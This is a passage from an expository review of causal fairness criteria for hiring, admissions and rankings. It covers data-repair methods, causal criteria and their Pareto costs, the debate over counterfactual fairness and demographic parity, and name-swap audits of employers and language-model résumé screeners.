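The criteria also differ in how they treat paths that contain both a proxy and a resolving variable. Salimi and colleagues prove that a system is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute to the decision passes through a resolving variable. The path from gender to hobbies to department to decision is therefore acceptable, even if hobbies are a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues treat any path through a proxy as discrimination, but only potentially, because the effects of different paths can cancel.

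### Adding and removing rows

Checking justifiable fairness directly would require the causal graph. Capuchin instead enforces a condition on the training labels $Y$ that is sufficient without one:

$$Y \perp (A,Z)\mid R,$$

where $Z$ contains every variable that is neither protected nor resolving. Among people with identical resolving variables, the label must be statistically independent of gender and everything else. A classifier that learns the label's probabilities correctly will then base its predictions only on $R$. Once an intervention fixes $R$, gender can't affect those predictions, whichever way the arrows run between the other variables. The user therefore only has to list the resolving variables. *CausalPre* (2025), a later repair method, uses the same idea in graph form. It removes the arrows from protected and inadmissible attributes to the label and leaves all the others in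 place.

The list of resolving variables has to be complete, though. In the second college, admission is justifiably fair with department as the only resolving variable, but the condition fails because the labels still depend on qualifications within each department. A repair based on that list would train the classifier to ignore qualifications, so the user has to list them too. An employer who forgot to list a relevant skills test would have the same problem, even if men and women did equally well on it.

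Suppose the training data to be repaired contain seven past applicants with the same values for the resolving variables. The employer hired two of the five men and neither of the two women. Independence requires the same hiring rate for both genders.

| Training data | Men hired | Men rejected | Women hired | Women rejected | Rows changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | – |
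| Remove one rejected man and one rejected woman, add a hired woman | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Remove both hired men | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Salimi and colleagues use the same counts in a worked example, with letters instead of people, and get the three-row repair. Their stated aim is to change as few rows as possible, but the two-row repair is smaller and leaves nobody hired. Deleting both women's rows would also take only two changes. The smallest repair can therefore produce poor training data for hiring software when few people share the same resolving variables.

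One of Capuchin's three methods for finding a repair uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many weighted logical conditions as possible. Under the required conditions, if the data contain one person's features and another person's label, and the two people have the same resolving variables, the data must also contain that combination of features and label. Optional conditions favour leaving each row unchanged. A "soft" version enforces only a small fraction of the required conditions, so the repair is partial. Another method, matrix factorisation, replaces each table of features against labels with a nearby one whose rows are proportional.

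The third, independent coupling, keeps the overall hiring rate among people with the same resolving variables and applies it to everyone. Here, each man and each woman would count as two-sevenths hired. In formulas, the repaired probabilities are

$$P'(Y\mid A,Z,R)=P(Y\mid R).$$

A perfect classifier trained on these data would make the same predictions as one trained on the original data with every column except $R$ deleted. An exact repair therefore offers no gain in accuracy over deleting those columns, but it helps an organisation that has to release the full dataset.

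### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Salimi and colleagues tested the repairs on Adult, a US census dataset of about 48,000 people used to predict who has a high income. They treated occupation, education, age, working hours and some other variables as resolving, and marital status as inadmissible. The income figures for married people cover the whole household, and a larger share of men than women in the data are married, so marital status produces a misleading gender gap.

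They measured discrimination by the odds ratio for people with the same relevant resolving variables $r$:

$$\delta(r)=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,r)\,/\,P(\hat Y=0\mid A=0,r)}{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,r)\,/\,P(\hat Y=0\mid A=1,r)}.$$

A ratio of 1 indicates no discrimination. The partial MaxSAT repair removed almost 50% of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%. All the methods reduced bias for each of the three kinds of classifier tested. The remaining bias was not statistically significant in most cases, and it usually favoured women. The repairs reduced bias about as much as deleting gender and marital status did, but kept accuracy much higher. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the repairs being approximate, which fits the formula above. The repaired data let the classifier use some of the information that an exact repair would have removed.

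The COMPAS experiment used about 7,000 records and treated prior convictions, charge severity and age as resolving variables, so the repairs addressed only the direct influence of race. All of the repairs moved the odds ratio closer to 1, and some also improved accuracy by preventing the classifier from fitting chance patterns.

They also compared actual reoffending with the COMPAS scores. Among people with similar records, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between racial groups was 0.7 to 0.9 for reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for a high score. The racial gap in scores was about twice as large, in odds, as the gap in reoffending. COMPAS may use inputs that the dataset lacks, which could explain some of the gap. Justifiable fairness would still count that part of the gap as unfair unless the user lists those inputs as resolving.

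Two earlier repair methods, designed mainly to achieve demographic parity, did worse on a simplified version of the COMPAS data. They brought the groups' overall averages closer but widened the gap between members of different groups with the same convictions and charges, though not always by a statistically significant amount. FairGen had a similar effect on the loan rankings.

### Replacing the decision with a place

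There seems to be no published version of justifiable fairness for rankings, so the definition here is a new adaptation, not an established one. It follows the general approach that Pitoura and colleagues describe for group criteria, which replaces a favourable decision with a good position. Let $\tau_i$ be the place of applicant $i$. For every $k$ and every set $F$ that contains the resolving variables, the ranking should satisfy

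$$P(\tau_i\le k\mid do(A_i=0),do(F_i=f))=P(\tau_i\le k\mid do(A_i=1),do(F_i=f)).$$

The intervention sets one applicant's gender and fixed variables and leaves the other applicants unchanged. Changing the whole pool would hide a uniform penalty, as shown in the section on counterfactual scores.

The eight applicants from the opening example show why one value of $k$ isn't enough. We replace Dana with an applicant whose experience is fixed and whose error term is drawn with equal probability from the eight in the original list. This applicant must score above Mark's 77 to reach the top four and above Tom's 90 to rank first.

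| Experience fixed at | Top four, as a man | Top four, as a woman | First, as a man | First, as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 years | 75% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The software deducts four points from a woman in every row. For a woman with ten years of experience, the deduction does not change her chance of an interview but removes any chance of first place. Requiring equality for every $k$ is the same as requiring the whole distribution of places to be equal. Comparing average places would be a weaker test, since gains at one end of the list can offset losses at the other.

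If the criterion holds for applicants' places against every possible group of rivals, it must also hold for their scores. Against a single rival with score $s$, an applicant comes first with probability $P(S_i>s)$. If this probability is the same for a man and a woman at every $s$, their scores have the same distribution. An employer can therefore check the scores to establish that the places meet the criterion, whereas checking one particular list may miss a penalty that lowers an applicant's score without dropping it below a rival's.

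Capuchin could repair training data in which each past applicant has a separate grade, as long as the grades fall into a limited number of categories. Ordered lists are harder to repair, because adding or deleting one person changes other people's places. Sorting can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a consistent difference in rank, a problem that yes-or-no decisions mostly avoid. After an exact repair, people with the same resolving variables should get the same score. If the trained model still gives women a thousandth of a point less, every woman will rank below every man with the same qualifications. An employer could prevent this by rounding the scores and breaking ties at random.

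The closest published work is CONDOR, the audit of finished rankings described earlier, which uses each person's rescaled position as the outcome. Ferrara links passing the audit to interventional fairness, but only for direct influence. Yang and colleagues also compare positions, but their definition is counterfactual.

### When some arrows have no known direction

Capuchin avoids needing the causal graph by enforcing a condition stricter than necessary. Another approach is to learn as much of the graph as the data allow. Independence patterns in the data often don't determine which way an arrow points. For example, if education affects experience and experience affects skill, the pattern is the same as if both arrows ran the other way. Learning algorithms then return a graph in which some lines have no direction.

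Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, train predictors with such graphs. Their "interventional fairness" fixes only the resolving variables, so it is weaker than either of Salimi's last two criteria. The school with a men's and a women's department would pass, provided qualifications are resolving. They add a penalty for unfairness to the usual prediction error:

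$$\text{error}+\lambda\left|P(\hat Y\mid do(A=a),do(R=r))-P(\hat Y\mid do(A=a'),do(R=r))\right|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the predictor fairer but usually less accurate. The penalty can be calculated from the graph and the data if and only if no undirected line joins a variable that the intervention sets to one that it doesn't. This condition is often easy to meet when the intervention sets only gender, because an employer can assume that nothing else in an application causes gender and so point every line away from it. Setting experience as well can make the calculation impossible if nobody knows whether experience affects skill or skill affects experience. In that case, Zuo and colleagues list all the possible directions and average the unfairness over the resulting graphs.

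A simpler method uses only the resolving variables and features that gender does not affect. This guarantees fairness, but it made predictions much less accurate in the simulations, which had no resolving variables. On a dataset of 32,581 borrowers with age as the protected attribute, the method could not be used because age affected every feature. The penalised predictor allowed a compromise between fairness and accuracy in both cases. The main simulations derived the partly directed graphs from the true ones instead of learning them from data, so they don't show how much errors in learning the graphs would affect the results. A test on 395 students estimated unfairness from only 19 simulated cases for women and 20 for men.

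*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups variables into clusters, such as physical test scores or medical results for a physically demanding job, and learns only the arrows between clusters, which requires far fewer statistical tests. The method also replaces Zuo's average with the worst case over the possible adjustments for common causes, so that milder graphs can't mask one that shows severe unfairness.

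On the Adult dataset, Chikahara's method scored a random high earner above a random low earner with probability 0.829, compared with 0.812 for Zuo's method and 0.874 for a predictor without any fairness constraint. Measured unfairness was 0.014 for Chikahara's method, 0.015 for Zuo's and 0.030 without a constraint. The difference in unfairness between the two methods is far smaller than the variation between runs. The unfairness measurement relies on a causal graph from earlier work because nobody knows the true one. Both methods assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded features.

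## Whether enforcing a causal criterion makes anyone better off

A college or employer that adopts a causal criterion has fewer decisions open to it, and the applicants it meant to protect may not benefit. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel prove that, for almost every population, a college enforcing any of several causal criteria could have admitted a more diverse class with more future graduates.

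### A college with two goals

The college in their example has places for a fixed share of its applicants and knows only each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting someone with features $x$ is

$$u(x)=P(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{target group}].$$

The target group is an under-represented race, and $\lambda\ge 0$ is the weight given to diversity. With $\lambda=1/4$, belonging to the target group counts as much as 25 percentage points of graduation probability. The people running admissions may disagree about $\lambda$, but they all want more graduates and none objects to more diversity.

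One policy Pareto dominates another if at least one person in this set of people prefers it and nobody in the set prefers the other. It strongly dominates if everyone in the set prefers it. The dominating policy must also fit within the available places.

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider five criteria. The first three in the table limit the effect of decisions on disparities, and the last two limit the effect of race on decisions.

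| Criterion | What the college must ensure |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same for each race |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Each race has the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Each race has the same admission rate among similar applicants whose outcomes would be the same if admitted and the same if rejected |
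| Counterfactual fairness | Among applicants with the same race and score, the admission rate would stay the same if their race were different |
| Path-specific fairness | As above, but the change of race passes only along chosen paths |

### Too many conditions for two cut-offs

The proof starts with a college that admits one applicant and rejects another of the same race who is more likely to graduate. Swapping the two would produce more graduates and leave diversity unchanged, so everyone would prefer it. A policy that no other policy dominates must therefore set a cut-off within each racial group and admit applicants whose chance of graduating is above it.

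With two groups, the college has two cut-offs. Once it chooses one, the number of places determines the other, so it has only one free choice, which is enough to satisfy one equation. Counterfactual equalised odds requires two equations to hold, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. Both could hold by coincidence, but moving a few applicants who would not graduate across a cut-off would break the second equation without affecting the first.

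The phrase "almost every" allows for this kind of coincidence. If there are finitely many types of applicant, each possible population can be described by a list of the proportions of each type. The exceptional populations take up no volume in the space of all such lists, just as a line takes up no area in a square. Nilforoshan and colleagues extend the idea to continuous features using a concept called prevalence.

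The theorem covers every criterion in the table except the first, counterfactual predictive parity. That criterion imposes only one equation, so a policy can sometimes meet it without being dominated. A separate result rules this out in a common case, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' chances follow beta distributions of a similar form. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) restates the general conclusion more cautiously, saying that both families of definitions "typically" lead to strongly dominated policies.

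The theorem shows that a better policy exists but gives no lower limit on how much better it is. A simulation gives some idea of how large the improvement could be.

### When everyone must have the same chance

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group. Race affects educational opportunity $E$, which averages 0 in the target group and 1 among the others. Opportunity affects preparation $M$, and both affect the test score $T$:

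$$M=E+\epsilon_M,\qquad T=50+4E+4M+EM+7\epsilon_T.$$

The random terms are standard normal, and $E$ also has a standard deviation of 1. An admitted applicant graduates with probability $1/(1+e^{-M})$. The target group therefore has an average score of 51 and an average graduation probability of 50%, compared with 60 and 68% for the other applicants. The college can admit half the applicants.

Each of the five criteria leads to a strongly dominated policy in this population. Under counterfactual fairness, the best available policy is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50% chance. The same is true under path-specific fairness when the only forbidden path runs from race through opportunity to the test score. The approximate figures below, calculated from the equations, compare the lottery with one alternative.

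| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Admitted students who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 30,800 |
| Cut-off of 47 for the target group, 61 for the others | 20,000 | 37,700 |

Suppose the college admits every high scorer from the majority group. Had these applicants belonged to the target group, perhaps 70% would still have scored high and 30% would have scored low. Counterfactual fairness requires the average admission rate of these counterparts to be 100% too. That is possible only if all of them get in, so the college must admit both high and low scorers from the target group. The majority group's low scorers also have counterparts in the target group, all of whom get in, so the college must admit them as well. Since it has places for only half of the applicants, the only option left is a lottery that gives everyone the same 50% chance.

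The argument requires that any applicant could have had any test score if their race had been different. The college could still use features that race does not affect. For example, if it also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit applicants by age alone but still not by test score.

The argument fails if a change of race shifts every score by the same constant, because cut-offs that differ by that constant satisfy the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare in practice, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways that vary from person to person. However, uniform effects are common in the models researchers fit, including the additive version of CIF-Rank.

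### From admissions to a shortlist

The swap argument also applies to a ranking with a fixed number of interviews. If a shortlist includes one woman and leaves out a better-qualified one, swapping them improves the shortlist. To avoid this at every shortlist length, a ranking must keep the members of each group in order of merit. Additive CIF-Rank does so when the original scores are in that order, because it gives everyone in a group the same adjustment.

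In the opening example, a uniform shift of fourteen points separates the men's and women's scores. Ranked by counterfactual score, the first four of the eight applicants are Anna, Tom, Dana and Paul. If merit means the score without the four-point deduction for women, these are also the four best applicants, so the employer loses no merit by enforcing the criterion. If the employer could interview only three people, Dana would get an interview instead of Paul, whose merit score is four points higher. That shortlist has more women but less merit than one with Paul in Dana's place, so neither dominates the other.

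If the effect of gender varied unpredictably from person to person, the outcome would be much worse, because an employer who knew only features that gender affects would have to rank applicants in random order. The averaging argument would apply to an applicant's chance of reaching the top $k$, for every $k$ and any given set of rivals.

The counting argument is harder to apply here. It treats the number of places as a share of a large population, but a pool of eight allows only a limited number of shortlists, and admission rates will seldom match exactly. It also assumes that applicants' estimated merit varies continuously. If many applicants share the same value, as they do with whole-number scores from 1 to 10, more policies may be undominated. For path-specific fairness, the theorem also requires the criterion to hold separately in at least two subgroups. The averaged formula for forbidden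 paths given earlier is a single equation, so two cut-offs may be able to satisfy it.

Another assumption is that all decision-makers agree on the order of merit within each group and measure diversity by the number of people selected from each group. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study non-causal measures of group fairness and find that the best trade-offs again use a separate threshold for each group. But some of these thresholds are upper limits, which favour people with lower chances of success. For example, an employer who wants equal success rates among the men and women it hires might achieve this by choosing weaker candidates from the stronger group, which it could not do by selecting from the top of a list ranked by merit.

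The dominating policy in the simulation uses different cut-offs for different races. Some people consider this wrong whatever the results, and the theorem excludes their preferences.

### A constraint or one goal among several

For people who object on principle, fairness is a constraint on how an institution may decide, and showing that it makes some outcomes worse does not refute it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) takes a related view. Silva, who co-wrote the original counterfactual fairness paper, describes the criterion as a filter on the information a predictor may use. The institution can build the most accurate predictor possible within that limit, and can pursue other goals, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds, when it turns predictions into decisions. Silva thinks that anyone who expects the criterion alone to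 settle Pareto optimality or ranking constraints has seriously misunderstood it.

This is a good answer to the claim that a fair policy should also be the best one by other standards. It is less convincing against the lottery result, where the filter removes everything the college knows.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) argue in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* that a constraint forbidding a policy already changes the decision-maker's goals, as if the policy had a utility of minus infinity, so it is better to change the goals openly. In their hiring example, an employer wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours worked. Parental leave, the protected attribute, reduces those hours. Since leave comes after the application, it can't affect anything the applicant wrote. Software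 that guesses from age and gender who will take leave therefore satisfies both counterfactual and interventional fairness.

They propose adjusting the hours in the employer's goal for parental leave, so that someone who knew the quality of an applicant's work would gain nothing by also knowing about leave. The employer still has to decide which features are legitimate, as it does with resolving variables. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise favour putting diversity into the utility function. Causal reasoning would then be used to predict each policy's effects, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate these effects and to find out what people want.

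### What counts as accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate how much each causal path contributes to the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness. They remove one effect at a time from a predictor and record how much its error increases and how much the gap between groups shrinks. On several real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict.

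Their method applies to the scoring equations from the opening example, with the software's score as the quantity to predict. The assumptions are that half of the applicants are women, that the error terms are independent, and that experience varies within each gender as it does among the eight applicants. A constant term, which their linear example omits, lets the predictor match the overall average score.

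| Predictor | Increase in mean squared error | Remaining gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Uses experience and gender | 0 | 14 points |
| Uses experience only | 4 | 10 points |
| Uses neither | 143 | 0 |
| Uses experience relative to the average for one's own gender | 49 | 0 |

Removing the direct effect closes four points of the gap and adds four units of error. Removing the indirect effect as well closes ten more points but adds another 139 units of error, so an employer would have a much stronger business case for keeping experience than for keeping the deduction.

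The loss is smaller in the last row because that method keeps the differences in experience between people of the same gender. It satisfies counterfactual fairness, which concerns the total effect, but not Plečko and Bareinboim's stricter requirement that the direct and indirect effects each be zero. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) generalises this approach by combining each person's actual and counterfactual features. Dana has seven years of experience and would have had nine as a man, so averaging the two gives her eight, while Mark's average is six. The fairness guarantee is exact when the error terms can be worked out from the data, as they can here. Otherwise the method draws them at random, and fairness holds only if the counterfactual world uses the same draw.

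All these losses in accuracy are measured against the score, which is assumed to be correct. But four units of the error in the table depend on how well a predictor reproduces the score's deduction for being a woman. If that deduction is unrelated to job performance, removing it makes the predictor more accurate about performance, even though its measured error increases.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) develop this objection in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They measure accuracy in an imagined fair world in which the protected attribute affects neither the outcome nor the features used to predict it. There, treating the groups differently would not improve predictions, so fairness does not reduce accuracy. Since nobody can observe the fair world, they approximate it by adjusting the training and test data. They then train models with increasingly strong fairness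 penalties. On simulated data and on US mortgage data, the penalties did not reduce performance after the adjustment.

The simulation can check the adjusted data against the true fair world, but the mortgage test can't. If an adjustment makes outcomes independent of the protected attribute, a fairness penalty should reduce performance only slightly, whether or not the adjustment was right. The argument also depends on treating every group difference as unfair, although the researchers say it can be extended to allow some causal paths.

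Silva raises a serious criticism of counterfactual fairness, which is that lenders are repaid in the real world rather than in one without prejudice. A business owner who faces local prejudice may fail to repay a loan that would have been safe without it, and a student admitted despite disadvantages may continue to face them at college. Silva argues that institutions should bear more of the consequences of failure, for example through public funds that cover part of a lender's risk. Without such support, applicants selected by a fair score could end up worse off.

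### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a causal model adds little to the simpler requirement of equal selection rates. They present two theorems, one going from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity and the other from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness.

One theorem is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, assuming that predictions depend only on background factors, such as talent or effort, and that these have the same distribution in every group. Parity then follows for the same reason as it did for CIF-Rank's scores when no mediator was resolving. Kusner and colleagues gave conditions for parity in an appendix to their original paper, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness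 implies parity for Berkeley if there are no unobserved confounders. Without such confounders, a test that rejects parity also rejects counterfactual fairness.

Silva accepts this direction under these assumptions but points out that counterfactual fairness does not require the assumptions. A counterfactually fair predictor may use features that differ between groups if the protected attribute does not affect them. Suppose an employer hires everyone who lives nearby and no one else, and that 60% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live nearby because of where their families once settled. If changing an applicant's ethnicity would leave the address unchanged, the rule is counterfactually fair, even though it hires 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Path-specific versions of the criterion don't generally imply parity either.

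Rosenblatt and Witter also prove the converse, which is more controversial, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. They use the prediction itself as the background factor. Parity makes this factor independent of group, and a predictor that outputs the factor does not change when the group does.

An employer who hires the more skilled half of the men and the less skilled half of the women satisfies parity. In Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, the background factor would be "gets hired", and the rule would count as counterfactually fair. But if the employer observes skill, and a less skilled woman would also have been a less skilled man, she would have been rejected as a man. Silva objects that calling a prediction a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start with only a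 predictor and choose the causal model themselves. Silva, like Nilforoshan and colleagues, treats the causal model as a claim about the world that the predictor has to satisfy.

Silva also gives a less contrived counterexample. Suppose test scores are normally distributed in each group, and an employer ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average. This satisfies parity. Let $z$ be a woman's standing among women, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores people would have as women and as men. Her standing among men, had she been one, then has the distribution

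$$N(\rho z,\;1-\rho^2).$$

If $\rho=1$, her standing stays the same and the ranking is counterfactually fair. If $\rho=0.5$ and she is one standard deviation above the women's average, her expected score as a man would be half a standard deviation above the men's average, with a 28% chance of her scoring below that average. No experiment can reveal $\rho$, because nobody's score is observed both as a woman and as a man.

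Rosenblatt and Witter use the same standardisation as one of their benchmark methods. They value it because it keeps the members of each group in their original order. In their experiments, the methods designed for counterfactual fairness reordered people considerably. Silva replies that the original order came from a regression that predicted the true outcomes poorly, so there was little reason to preserve it. For a shortlist, though, the swap argument requires keeping the order within each group, provided that order reflects merit.

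The unknown correlation also determines whether the lottery result applies. If $\rho=1$, an employer can standardise the scores, satisfy both parity and counterfactual fairness, and still choose the best applicants from each group. If $\rho$ is even slightly below 1, and the employer knows only gender and the test score, the only counterfactually fair way to choose interviewees is a lottery.

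## Swapping the name on a résumé: audits of employers and language models

A name-swap audit changes only a demographic signal, such as the name at the top of a résumé, and compares the outcomes. Researchers use this comparison because they cannot observe how an applicant would have scored as a member of another group. Researchers in the United Kingdom were testing employers with fictitious applications by 1970, and since about 2023 others have used the method on language models.

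### From newspaper advertisements to company websites

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each kind a distinctively Black name and the other a White name. Applicants with White names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about fifteen. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports the gap in callback rates as about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. A White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé also helped White applicants more than Black applicants.

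Earlier tests sent matched pairs of trained actors to interviews, but the two actors could differ in ways that nobody recorded, and they knew the purpose of the study. Randomly assigning names to résumés avoids both problems, because the same résumé sometimes has a White name and sometimes a Black one.

Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were much more common in one racial group on Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records, because many respondents did not recognise them as Black names. They write that, strictly speaking, their experiment measured the effect of the "racial soundingness of names".

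In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the contact rate for Black names, far below the 50% in the earlier experiment, partly because employers replied much more often overall than they had in that experiment. Companies differed widely, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

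### What the swap holds fixed

Suppose an auditor replaces Dana's name with a man's and changes nothing else. Her score rises from 74 to 78, not to the 88 that she would have got as a man with two more years of experience. For applicant $i$ with experience $m_i$, the swap measures

$$S_i(\text{man's name},\,m_i)-S_i(\text{woman's name},\,m_i).$$

Experience has the same value in both terms, whereas counterfactual fairness would let it change with gender. The swap therefore measures the four points of direct effect but not the ten points that come through experience.

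Software can pass either test and fail the other. Without the four-point deduction, this software would pass a name-swap audit but violate counterfactual fairness. With the ten-point bonus for women that makes these scores counterfactually fair, it would fail the audit by ten points.

Counterfactual fairness holds fixed whatever the protected attribute does not affect. A name-swap audit also holds fixed things that the attribute does affect, such as experience, yet recent papers often treat the two as the same. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, count any change of score after a name swap as a violation of counterfactual fairness. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe what the criterion holds fixed in the same way as above, but conclude that it matches the audit almost exactly.

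Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, make two separate sets of counterfactuals from tables of data instead of résumés. For the first set, they change only the protected attribute. For the second, they ask a language model to change any other features it judges the attribute to affect. The second set is closer to the original definition of counterfactual fairness, but its accuracy depends on the language model's causal assumptions.

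Swapping the name also leaves other signs of group membership in the résumé. A résumé given a man's name may still mention captaining a women's chess team. If the software already infers gender from such details, changing the name makes little difference, and the audit underestimates how much gender matters. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine language models on 620 résumés without names or similar identifiers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which summarises that experiment, reports that the prose still revealed the applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* kept the applicants' declared languages constant, so the languages alone cannot explain this.

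### A gap that changed direction

Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) is the best-known early audit of ranking by language models. They tested models that turn a whole text into an embedding, which software can use to sort résumés by similarity to a job description. Résumés with White-associated names often ranked above those with Black-associated names.

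Many later results show the opposite pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, and the model decided whether to offer each candidate a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. That almost equals the gap Kline and colleagues found among large employers, although *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives their figure as 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

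The paper suggests that the reversal came from later training that developers used to improve the models' behaviour. A single 2023 model is weak evidence of a change between generations, and the audit did not vary the training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) examined the training more directly. It reports that the training shifted the models' internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds for Black and female candidates. The same training shifted the representation of disability towards lower odds, and the models penalised disabled candidates.

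### One applicant's score and place

Yes-or-no answers are simple to compare, but many hiring systems produce a ranking. In the opening example, an auditor could put a man's name on one woman's application at a time, leaving all the others unchanged. Each of the four women would gain four points, but only Dana would change places, moving from fifth to fourth. An auditor who compared only places would detect the penalty for just one of the four women.

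Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured both scores and ranks in this way. They used 572 real CVs without names, grouped by occupation into eleven pools of 41 to 65 people. For each test they added one line to one CV, giving either a name or an explicit statement of a trait such as gender. They then rescored that CV and kept its rivals' scores fixed.

The audit tested two decision models, JEV and Laya, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and two models that write text, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also scored the original CVs seven times to measure how much the results vary when the CVs stay the same.

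| Model | Top-five places that differ in a rerun | Top-five candidates who drop out after one line is added |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |

JEV's effects were small. The largest difference in scores was 0.37 points out of 100, favouring CVs that stated an African origin over those that stated a North American one. On average, an added line moved a CV by less than 0.4 places. A man's name pushed 8.2% of the top-five candidates out of the top five (nine of 110 cases), compared with 2.7% for a woman's name (three of 110).

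The comparison between the two names matters more than either percentage, because the original CVs had no name. Laya, for example, gives identical results in every rerun, yet almost any added line moved a CV down by one or two places, including lines for the reference groups. An auditor who tested only women's names might have reported a penalty for women, when most of the drop came from adding a line. Despite its consistency, Laya was also barely better than chance at recognising suitable candidates.

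Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant effect on scores or places. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this does not prove the models are unbiased. GPT-6 Luna's scores varied eight times as much between runs as JEV's, enough to hide an effect of the size found in JEV. The rerun column is also an imperfect comparison, because every CV's score can vary in a rerun but only the altered CV's can in the audit. That may be why the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol are lower after an added line than in a rerun.

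### When the whole pool changes

Yashwant and colleagues tested a ranking method like those used in applicant tracking systems, the software companies use to manage job applications. For each of five jobs, language models wrote neutral résumés for 100 candidates and then rewrote each résumé in nine versions. Another model ranked the résumés by their similarity to the job description. The researchers present this as an illustration of their method, not as an audit of a deployed product.

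Each of the nine versions combines several attributes. The neutral applicant is a young man with a French name who lives nearby and has no disability. The largest shifts in score and rank are for an older woman with a French name and a disability. This comparison can't separate the effects of her age, sex and disability.

The scores hardly changed. The nine versions averaged between 0.001 and 0.007 higher than the neutral résumés on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranks changed more, moving up or down by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100. But the software ranked each version only against other résumés of the same version, which hides a penalty that applies equally to every résumé in the pool, as the section on counterfactual scores explained. The rank changes therefore show that the rewriting affected some candidates more than others, but not that it put a group at a disadvantage.

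One of the pass marks, which allows up to 5% of candidates to move into or out of the top ten, is also more lenient than it looks. With 100 candidates, five people could move, two or three of them out, so a ranking could pass after losing a quarter of its top ten. The observed rates of 1.6% to 3.2% correspond to losing 8% to 16% of the top ten. Yashwant and colleagues compared the neutral résumés only with themselves, so their results don't show how many candidates would have left the top ten after a harmless rewording.

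Another problem is that a language model may accidentally alter the qualifications when it rewrites the résumés. The proposed check compares the similarity scores of the different versions. But the audit is testing these same scores, so a change could equally mean that the qualifications have changed or that the ranking method is biased.

### Equal averages, unequal individuals

Kline and colleagues found that companies contacted men and women at almost the same rate on average. But the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant who faces bias at one company does not benefit from the opposite bias at another.

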